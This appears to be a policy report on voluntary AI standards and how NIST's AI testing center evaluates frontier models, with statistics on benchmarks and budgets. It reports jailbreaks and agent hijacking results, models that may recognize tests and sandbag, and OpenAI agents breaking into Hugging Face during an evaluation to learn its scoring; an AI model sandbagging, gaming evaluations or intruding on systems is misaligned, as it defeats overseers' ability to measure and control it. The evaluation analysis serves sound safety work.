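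Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which assumes that a plant's emissions affect its legal compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. The researchers defend this by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than emission amounts. But a plant with badly maintained equipment might both pollute more and break more rules. The researchers got similar results without this assumption, but they then had to make another about the statistical distribution of the errors.

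### Why the results differ

Companies that adopt a voluntary standard differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups can overstate or understate the standard's effect. Suppose a plant that is already cutting emissions by 10% a year adopts a standard, and a plant cutting them by 2% doesn't. If both continue at the same rates, a simple comparison would suggest that the standard cut emissions by an extra eight percentage points a year, even though it had no effect.

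In these studies, dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, perhaps because membership gave them some protection from critics. People usually worry about the opposite case, in which cleaner firms join first. But a program full of dirty firms can also look effective when it isn't, because dirty plants still have cheap emissions cuts to make and so tend to improve faster than clean ones. King and Lenox accounted for each firm's starting emissions and still found no benefit.

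Audits are the most obvious difference between the two programs. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that outside audits made ISO 14001 work, and the plant managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly said that audits discouraged cheating. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which allowed a test of this idea. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. An auditor who checks procedures can approve a plant whose emissions haven't fallen. Audits alone are therefore a weak explanation for ISO 14001's results.

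King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, distinguished plants that had an environmental management system from plants that also had an ISO 14001 certificate for it. Plants with a system improved in the following year, but the certificate itself had no significant effect, although the researchers warn that they had few years of data. They consider this compatible with the finding that certified plants cut emissions more, since certified plants are more likely to have a working system.

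This is encouraging for the AI RMF, which has no certificate, because an organization might get most of the benefit by doing the work. But King and colleagues identified which plants had a system from the plants' reports of pollution-reduction activities, so the plants they counted had done something about pollution. An organization that has only written an AI policy isn't comparable.

Government regulation also matters. The plants in the ISO 14001 studies already faced inspectors, and those inspected more often were more likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would work if the law were weaker. King and Lenox make a similar point about nuclear power, where the industry's own safety institute was backed by a regulator. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.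 NIST has no such regulator to call on for frontier AI.

### What AI companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies.

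A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple the lowest, with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The worst results were for protecting *model weights*, the files that anyone who stole a model would need in order to run it. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores it describes.)

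These scores measure disclosure, so they can understate or overstate what companies actually do. Most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some points, though, were very easy to get. All 16 companies earned one for having an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium NIST had set up, although the researchers found it unclear whether members shared information about risks there. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images.

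Selection is a problem here too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum may have helped its members meet their commitments, but they were also leading developers with more to report and more public attention. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the commitments, so they couldn't tell how much the companies would have done without them. They recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have changed. The scores stop at the end of 2024, so they are weak evidence about the same companies in late 2026.

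### Who uses the AI RMF

Organizations don't have to tell NIST that they use the AI RMF, so nobody has a complete list of users. Claims about adoption also rest on very different kinds of evidence, as the example of the hospital with the message-sorting software shows.

| Kind of evidence | What it might establish about the hospital | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated use | Its managers say that they follow the AI RMF | They may apply three of the 72 subcategories |
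| Documented practice | It has a written plan for monitoring errors | Staff may ignore the plan |
| Audited practice | An outsider has confirmed that staff follow the plan | The plan may miss most errors |
| Outcomes | Fewer patients suffer harm than at similar hospitals that don't use the framework | Better-run hospitals may have adopted it first |

In their letter, the trade associations said companies had invested heavily in the framework. This is evidence of stated use, but the associations were asking the government to keep the framework. Surveys by companies that sell compliance software usually measure stated use as well, and the sellers have an interest in the results. These surveys are useful mainly for finding organizations whose records a researcher could then examine.

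On documented practice, Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment by Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke that compared AI companies with the AI RMF. Wang and colleagues note that all such scoring is limited by how little outsiders can see of a company's internal practices.

Neither a trade association's letter nor a score based on published documents can measure whether using the AI RMF reduces harm. Wang and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that there was still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work, because most were so new.

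Researchers could test whether the framework makes a difference in ordinary uses of AI. They could offer help with it to a random half of the hospitals about to buy the same software, then count the urgent messages each group missed. Frontier models are harder to study because the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that may never have happened before. Researchers would have to count near misses instead, and would need developers to report them.

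### The case for voluntary standards

Governments can agree on a voluntary standard quickly. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. But at the end of 2024, the average signatory could point to public evidence for only about half of what it had promised. Speed is an advantage when the alternative is no rule for several years, but voluntary standards speed up agreement on a text more than they speed up changes in what companies do.

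Supporters also argue that companies are more candid when they don't expect punishment. OpenAI and Anthropic did give the Center access to their models under voluntary agreements. The other 14 signatories got no point for sharing information with the government.

The pollution data give mixed support to the argument about candor. Plants spent less time out of compliance in states whose regulators fined violators less often, which fits the argument. But about 25 states gave legal protection to companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations found in their own audits. The share of time plants spent out of compliance was about six percentage points higher in those states. Potoski and Prakash caution that a state may have chosen its policy in response to how its plants behaved.

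The third advantage is that voluntary standards are easy to revise. The White House changed the scope of its commitments within two months. The July version covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company behind the frontier would have promised almost nothing. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

NIST has used this advantage mainly to add profiles, and by early December 2026 it had not yet published a revision of the AI RMF itself. Easy revision also has drawbacks, which Potoski and Prakash (2013) describe in *Green Clubs*, a review of voluntary environmental programs. Companies may hesitate to join a program if its sponsor could later tighten the rules, and the public may distrust it if the sponsor could quietly loosen them.

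### The case against them

Critics' simplest objection is that nothing happens to a company that ignores a voluntary standard. This is largely true of Responsible Care but not of ISO 14001. Apart from the yearly audit, ISO 14001 had no obvious way to punish a certified plant that fell short, yet certified plants still seem to have done better. The pressure may have come from customers. King and colleagues found that plants were more likely to seek a certificate when their likely buyers were far away or abroad and couldn't easily check on them. A plant with such buyers has something to lose if it fails an audit. A company that stops following the AI RMF has no certificate to lose, and its customers may never find out.

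Another objection is that vague standards are hard to fail. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised "empowering trust and safety teams" and "advancing privacy", and Wang and colleagues name such wording as a main reason their scorers disagreed. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. ISO 14001 is also vague about results, but this did less damage because the EPA was collecting emissions figures anyway, so outsiders could see whether a plant had improved.

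Outside auditors may not be enough to resolve the complaint that AI companies grade themselves, since adding an auditor to Responsible Care didn't discernibly reduce emissions. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and have the data to judge each company. They add that research like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to publish so much. It would be very hard in frontier AI, which, even with California's incident reporting, has no public record of model behavior comparable to the EPA's record of emissions.

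A weak standard can also do harm by making a stronger rule seem unnecessary. Potoski and Prakash give the example of George W. Bush's administration, which set up voluntary programs on global warming in place of mandatory rules. But voluntary measures don't always prevent mandatory ones. Some frontier developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily when California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in SB 53.

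## How NIST's Center tests a frontier model

Testing a developer's models helps outsiders judge its promises, and this testing is the Center's main technical job. Its most detailed public account of a test concerns o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. The Center tested o1 with its British counterpart, and they published a joint report under their names at the time, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). o1 is weak by the standards of late 2026, but the Center was still testing models in much the same way in July 2026.

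### The agreement and the access

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the Center test their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the two agreements as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each is a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A developer could therefore probably stop sharing its models without breaking the law.

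The Center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026, support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators there can presumably use the government's secret knowledge about weapons. NIST had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that those with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. The Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then but has published only a handful.

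The Center usually accesses a closed American model through a cloud service, so it never holds the model's files. This protects the developer, but the Center's confidential test questions pass through somebody else's computers. Edwards notes that in March 2026 the Center began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. The Center avoids the problem with open-weight models by downloading the files and running them on its own cloud servers.

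The versions with weaker safeguards that developers often provide may still have some protection. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can also surround it with software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. For the ability tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center used versions of three American models without the surrounding software. All the models kept their trained refusals, so even these scores may understate what somebody could do with a stolen copy after training the refusals away.

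Some critics doubt that evaluators get enough access. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer complained that British evaluators seemed to have had only shallow access to an Anthropic model. They might therefore have missed dangerous abilities that users, with much more time, would eventually find. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who recalls "a lot of hand holding" by AI companies when intelligence agencies and others examined earlier models. Evaluators who depend on a developer to explain what its model can do probably won't look for much beyond what they are told.

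### Testing o1

The Center and its British counterpart each ran their own tests of o1 in three domains: biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The last matters because a model that is good at engineering can help someone build more capable systems.

For its cyber test, the Center chose Cybench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that researchers at Stanford University had built from four professional hacking competitions. In each of its 40 puzzles, the player has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or decoding something. A computer can score the result by checking whether the flag is correct.

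o1 worked on these puzzles as an agent, in a loop:

1. The Center's software sent o1 a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had tried so far.
2. o1 replied with a command, such as an instruction to run a program.
3. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record.
4. The loop started again, until o1 submitted the right flag or had sent 100 messages.

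Before trusting any scores, the staff had to make sure that o1's failures reflected the limits of its ability rather than problems with the test setup. They ran a trial on a separate set of tasks, read the results and corrected the prompts and the virtual computers. Then they ran the full test, found more problems, fixed what they could and ran it again. This work is called *elicitation*, and its aim is to bring out a model's full ability. The early version of o1 often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers, so the staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for it to recover.

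o1 attempted each puzzle ten times. Its average success rate over all the attempts was 34.5%. It solved 18 of the 40 puzzles (45%) at least once, a measure called Pass@10. The best of the four older models that the Center tested for comparison solved 14 (35%). No model solved any of the 16 puzzles that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

The choice between these measures depends on what the evaluator is worried about. o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the other models did. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three, and the last in only one, but Pass@10 counts all three equally. That is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. Pass@10 would be a poor way to judge software that sorts a hospital's messages, where any mistake could affect a patient.

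Cyber specialists from the Center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read records of the attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the puzzles were and what o1 might be able to do in real operations. Reading the records can reveal details the score doesn't show, such as that a model found the weakness in a system but made a typing error at the end. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* adds that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

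The Center now gets regular feedback from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government experts that it convenes. Evaluators from those agencies can also take part in the tests. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, separately agreed to cooperate with NIST on testing advanced models, according to the department's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

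The Center gave OpenAI its initial findings before o1's release and published a report on 18 December, 13 days after the release. Except in cryptography, o1 performed about as well overall as the older models. On a test of improving other AI models, for example, it scored 48% and the best older model scored 49%. The Center did not say whether OpenAI should release o1, and it told readers not to treat the results as evidence that the model was safe.

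A month earlier, the two institutes had published a similar test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also after the model's release. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the Center also tried publicly available *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse), and most of them worked.

### The reports on Chinese models

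Since 2025, the Center's published assessments have focused on Chinese open-weight models, as the White House's AI Action Plan directed. Some of these assessments include tests of *agent hijacking*, NIST's term for attacks that hide instructions in an email or other material an agent reads.

| Published | Model | Ability | Safeguards and other findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | R1-0528 followed hijackers' instructions 12 times as often as American frontier models |
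| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in software and hacking | Matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, and 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 | Resisted all public hijacking attacks, but refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits |
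| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, tested with the UK | Ahead of GLM-5.2 at hacking, and well behind the best American models | Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation was the broadest of these. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Center compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less.

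Both July reports came after administration officials reportedly told the Center in June to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### Whether the comparisons were fair

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the DeepSeek evaluation showed "American AI dominates", but the Center called the results preliminary and disclaimed any endorsement, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. The Center also limited its findings to the domains it had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

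Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* points out that the Center left out DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2. DeepSeek had released it only that week, so the Center could hardly have tested it, but the omission shows how quickly such a comparison goes out of date.

The claim about cost was weaker. NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the 35% figure came from a single American model. In the next DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough in performance and price to meet the Center's criteria for a comparison.

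Developers often report better results for their models than the Center does. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old, while the Center found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on a private software test the Center found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers can choose benchmarks on which their models do well. The Center says it chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it could not have picked them afterwards to make the model look bad, though its list could still have happened to favor American models.

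The Center also ran the Chinese models with their developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check for mistakes in its own setup. For the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, it used a prompt written by Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The tests of safeguards are harder to compare. The Center tested the American models with the protective software that the public gets, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding any. The results are useful to a company that plans to run its own copy of GLM-5.2, but they may understate the protection in Z.ai's online service. The Center acknowledged that tests of that service might give different results. It also pointed out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so GLM-5.2's good behavior in the tests offers limited protection.

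The political tests are the least balanced. The Center counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, using its own test because no standard one existed. This provides some information about DeepSeek, but the Center didn't report testing whether American models repeat another government's misleading claims. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the term "adversary AI", which is an odd phrase for a measurement agency, although the results on jailbreaks and hijacking don't depend on it.

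### What a score of 60% means

Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks, a score of 60%. With a different 50 tasks, it might have scored 54% or 68%. The *standard error* measures how much the score would typically vary from one random set of tasks to another. Here it is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, each way, from 46% to 74%.

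Now suppose a rival solves 35 of 50 separate tasks, or 70%, with an interval from 57% to 83%. It leads by 10 points, but the interval for the gap is wider than for either score because both scores are uncertain. The rival could be anywhere from about 9 points worse to 29 points better. The evaluators would need about 350 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

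They can do better by giving both models the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set. If the rival solved the same 30 tasks and five more, only those five would separate the models. If the models were equally good, the same one would solve all five about one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way, so this result is fairly good evidence that the rival is better. But if the rival solved 12 tasks that the first model missed, and the first model solved seven that the rival missed, the scores would still be 70% and 60%, and equally good models would split those 19 tasks at least that unevenly more than a third of the time by luck alone.

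The test of o1 had this problem. The Center reported scores of 45.0 ± 8.0% for o1 and 35.0 ± 7.6% for the best older model, and those ranges cover only one standard error. o1 solved every puzzle the older models solved, plus four that the best of them missed. By the coin-toss calculation, two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in eight. The Center warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error, and this 10-point difference probably does too.

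The Center's newer tests are larger. One has 285 hacking tasks, on which Opus 4.8 scored 48% and GLM-5.2 scored 39%. The margin of error on this 9-point gap is about 8 points either way, so the gap is just large enough to rule out a tie. In the o1 test, a gap of nearly the same size was not enough to rule one out.

In February 2026 the Center and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published NIST AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of such tests. NIST's *New Report* explains that the guide separates two measures that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions like them. If the Center had run every Cybench puzzle 1,000 times, it would have known o1's benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but it would still have been unsure about generalized accuracy because it had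 only 40 puzzles. An agency worried about real attacks cares about generalized accuracy, so a clear difference between two models on a benchmark may give it little reason to treat them differently.

NIST also recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It tried this method on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method gave narrower intervals in many cases but required more assumptions about the data. On one science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels barely matched the difficulty estimated from the models' results. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels were wrong.

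The Center uses a related method to combine many benchmarks into one score. It treats models like students taking an exam, and assumes that the chance of a model solving a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The Center estimated the eight-month lag by comparing such scores with the release dates of earlier models.

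A single overall figure can hide large differences between subjects. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, but finished about 200 points behind because it did much worse at hacking, software and abstract puzzles. Its lag is therefore close to zero for competition mathematics and larger than the average for some other uses. The mathematics benchmarks have also become too easy to separate the best models. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 95%, although Mythos Preview was far ahead at hacking.

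### Weak elicitation

Confidence intervals account for random sampling error but not for flaws in the test. If evaluators bring out only part of a model's ability, adding more tasks will narrow the interval around an estimate that is still too low.

In the Center's biology tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored well below human experts on most of the question sets. When the Center gave it software for analyzing biological data, its scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'. An evaluator who tested only the model alone would have underestimated what a user with the right software could do with it.

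Time and money limit the result too. o1 was still solving puzzles late in its 100-message allowance, when the other models had mostly stopped improving, so it might have solved more with a larger allowance. The two institutes spent significantly less on running the models than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost, and a criminal group that expected to steal millions of dollars could spend much more.

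Even details of the setup can change a score. The Center's report on GLM-5.2 gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, with a standard error of 0.9 points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gave GLM-5.2 24% on the same benchmark. The gap is nearly three times that standard error, which suggests that the evaluators ran the test differently.

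These errors mostly make a model look weaker than it is. A success can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure only shows that these evaluators didn't find it with the software and budget they had. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. This shows that it can attack small, poorly defended networks once somebody has given it a way in. The simulation was easier than many real networks because nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

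### Leaked questions and models that recognize a test

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where developers can easily collect benchmark questions and their answers without intending to cheat. This raises a model's scores and makes it look more capable than it is, just as a student who has seen an exam in advance can get a high score without understanding the subject.

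The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this pattern. On a well-known public software benchmark, it scored 74%, close to the 79% of Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites programs in another language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Leaked questions could explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but so could the different skills it requires. V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on a public hacking benchmark, where leaks would have helped it. Outsiders can't check whether the questions in private tests are any good.

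A newer problem is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. It might then refuse harmful requests more reliably than it does with real users, or perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests from an evaluator, but treats them differently because they look artificial, that rate is a poor guide to how often it will refuse such requests from the public.

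Modern agents can pay attention to the test itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, since a model can recognize the style of a test it has never seen. The Center's hijacking test, for example, uses an invented office with computer-generated emails and calendar entries, which a capable model might find suspicious.

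Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary use, have experts read the records for signs that a model noticed the test, and study what the model does after its release. The o1 report recommends the last of these for a different reason, to learn how people use and misuse a model's abilities. All three take much longer than running an automated benchmark.

### NIST's guidance and its program of secret tests

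NIST has responded to some of these problems with guidance for other evaluators. In January 2026 the Center published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing goals and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, companies that use AI, and outside testing firms. NIST concedes that benchmarks cannot meet every goal of an evaluation, but it considers them especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money.

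In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the effort to make tests more valid and easier to reproduce, and asked NIST to expand it. Princeton University researchers described their work on agent reliability in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Reliability deserves more attention because a single average doesn't measure it. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks, and another solves every task half the time. Both score 50%, but the first is much more useful to a business, which can learn which tasks to give it, while an attacker who can retry would prefer the second.

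To address leaked questions, a different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. Under the road map in NIST (2026), outside organizations contribute unpublished data and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty.

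The program began with three tests and the results of one model. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the first tests are for models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on other data. The approach should work well against leaked questions, but it does not address weak elicitation. None of the first three tests concerns weapons or hacking. The program is closer to NIST's traditional work of providing fair measurements than to the Center's search for dangerous abilities.

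NIST's November 2026 draft guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, addresses a more basic weakness of benchmarks, which is that they measure what a model can do alone. Uplift studies measure what a person can do with the model's help, which is mostly what a government worried about biological weapons wants to know. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

In an uplift study, researchers randomly divide people into groups, let only one group use the model and compare the results. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 novices completed the plan for a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 35 of 100 did so with the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 27. The model almost certainly helped, but a developer couldn't tell whether it helped a little or a lot. With only 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the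 interval would run from about –12 to 42, so the model might not have helped at all.

A benchmark can run overnight, but an uplift study needs participants, supervisors and often weeks of work. By the time it ends, the developer may have a better model. Evaluators also can't ethically ask participants to make a real pathogen, so they must choose a harmless task and argue that success at it predicts success at the dangerous one.

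## Money, staff and expertise at NIST

The Center has received $10 million a year in regular funding since fiscal 2024 (which began on 1 October 2023), according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST as a whole received $1.847 billion in fiscal 2026, but almost none of it was available for testing frontier models.

### Authorizing and appropriating

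Congress usually funds a program in two steps. An authorization law sets up the program and states how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriations law then provides the money, normally for one year. If Congress authorized $100 million for the Center and appropriated $10 million, the Center would have $10 million to spend.

Congress has so far funded the Center through appropriations, without a law that specifically authorizes it. Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill in June 2026. Even if it became law, Congress would still set the Center's budget each year through appropriations.

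The $20 million comes from a procedural limit, not an estimate of what testing costs. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, newly introduced House bills can't exceed a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the Center. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the amount "truly needed" would be closer to $100 million a year. An earlier draft he wrote with Trahan would have authorized that much.

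Accounts differ on why the committee didn't vote on the higher figure in June. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the Center would need. Transformer's sources say the procedural rule blocked such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase.

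### The budget for 2026

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 appropriations act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026). Most of the figures below come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* and from *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a background paper for the July hearing.

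| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research, without earmarks | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 |
| Repair and maintenance of NIST's buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 |
| **NIST total** | **1,156.9** | **1,847.1** | **853.9** |
| AI (part of research) | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| The Center (part of AI) | 10 | Up to 10 | 27 |

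NIST's budget appears to have grown by 60% in 2026. Earmarks, which are funds that Congress assigns to particular projects, made up 96% of the increase and 36% of the total budget. NIST cannot use earmarks to hire model evaluators, and its research funding excluding earmarks fell by $13 million. The $1.25 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee advertised for research in fields such as AI and quantum information science includes $405 million in earmarks.

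Congress gave two instructions about AI in a statement accompanying the act, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the Center. The first number is a floor and the second is a ceiling. On a literal reading, NIST could have given the Center $3 million and still followed both instructions. Even the full $10 million is only about 0.5% of NIST's total budget and 18% of its AI budget. (NIST's own submission puts the Center's existing base at $11 million, and it is unclear where the extra million comes from.)

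The Center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, split over two years. Transformer therefore puts the Center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of UK AISI's. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* says the fund pays for technology upgrades at civilian agencies. Since May 2025 the fund's managers have prioritized projects that will repay the full amount, although they may accept less for urgent cybersecurity work. If the Center has to repay the whole loan, it will owe as much as it gets in a year of regular funding. The loan is useful for buying equipment now, but it is a poor way to pay permanent staff.

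### What the Center might get in 2027

The President's request for 2027 would cut NIST's total budget by 54%. Excluding earmarks, which agencies don't normally request, the cut would be 28%. About half of that smaller cut would come from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers, and most of the rest would come from research.

AI is the only research area for which NIST requests an increase, all of it for the Center. NIST wants $11 million more for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million more for research and published evaluations. This would bring the Center's budget to $27 million.

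The Center would gain money while some other programs lost it. NIST's biotechnology program, which has scientists who could help design biological tests, would drop from $57 million to $38 million. The Commerce Department's overall budget would shrink by 12%, but its export control bureau would gain $215 million, about 13 times the Center's increase. By that measure, the administration wants to expand model testing but gives it a much lower priority than export controls.

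The House Appropriations Committee sent its own bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the full House in May. According to the committee Democrats' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, the bill would keep the manufacturing partnership and provide $725 million for research outside earmarks, slightly less than the President requested. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) puts NIST's total at around $1 billion and describes this as a $160 million cut, which is correct only if earmarks are excluded. The Democrats' summary gives no separate figure for the Center.

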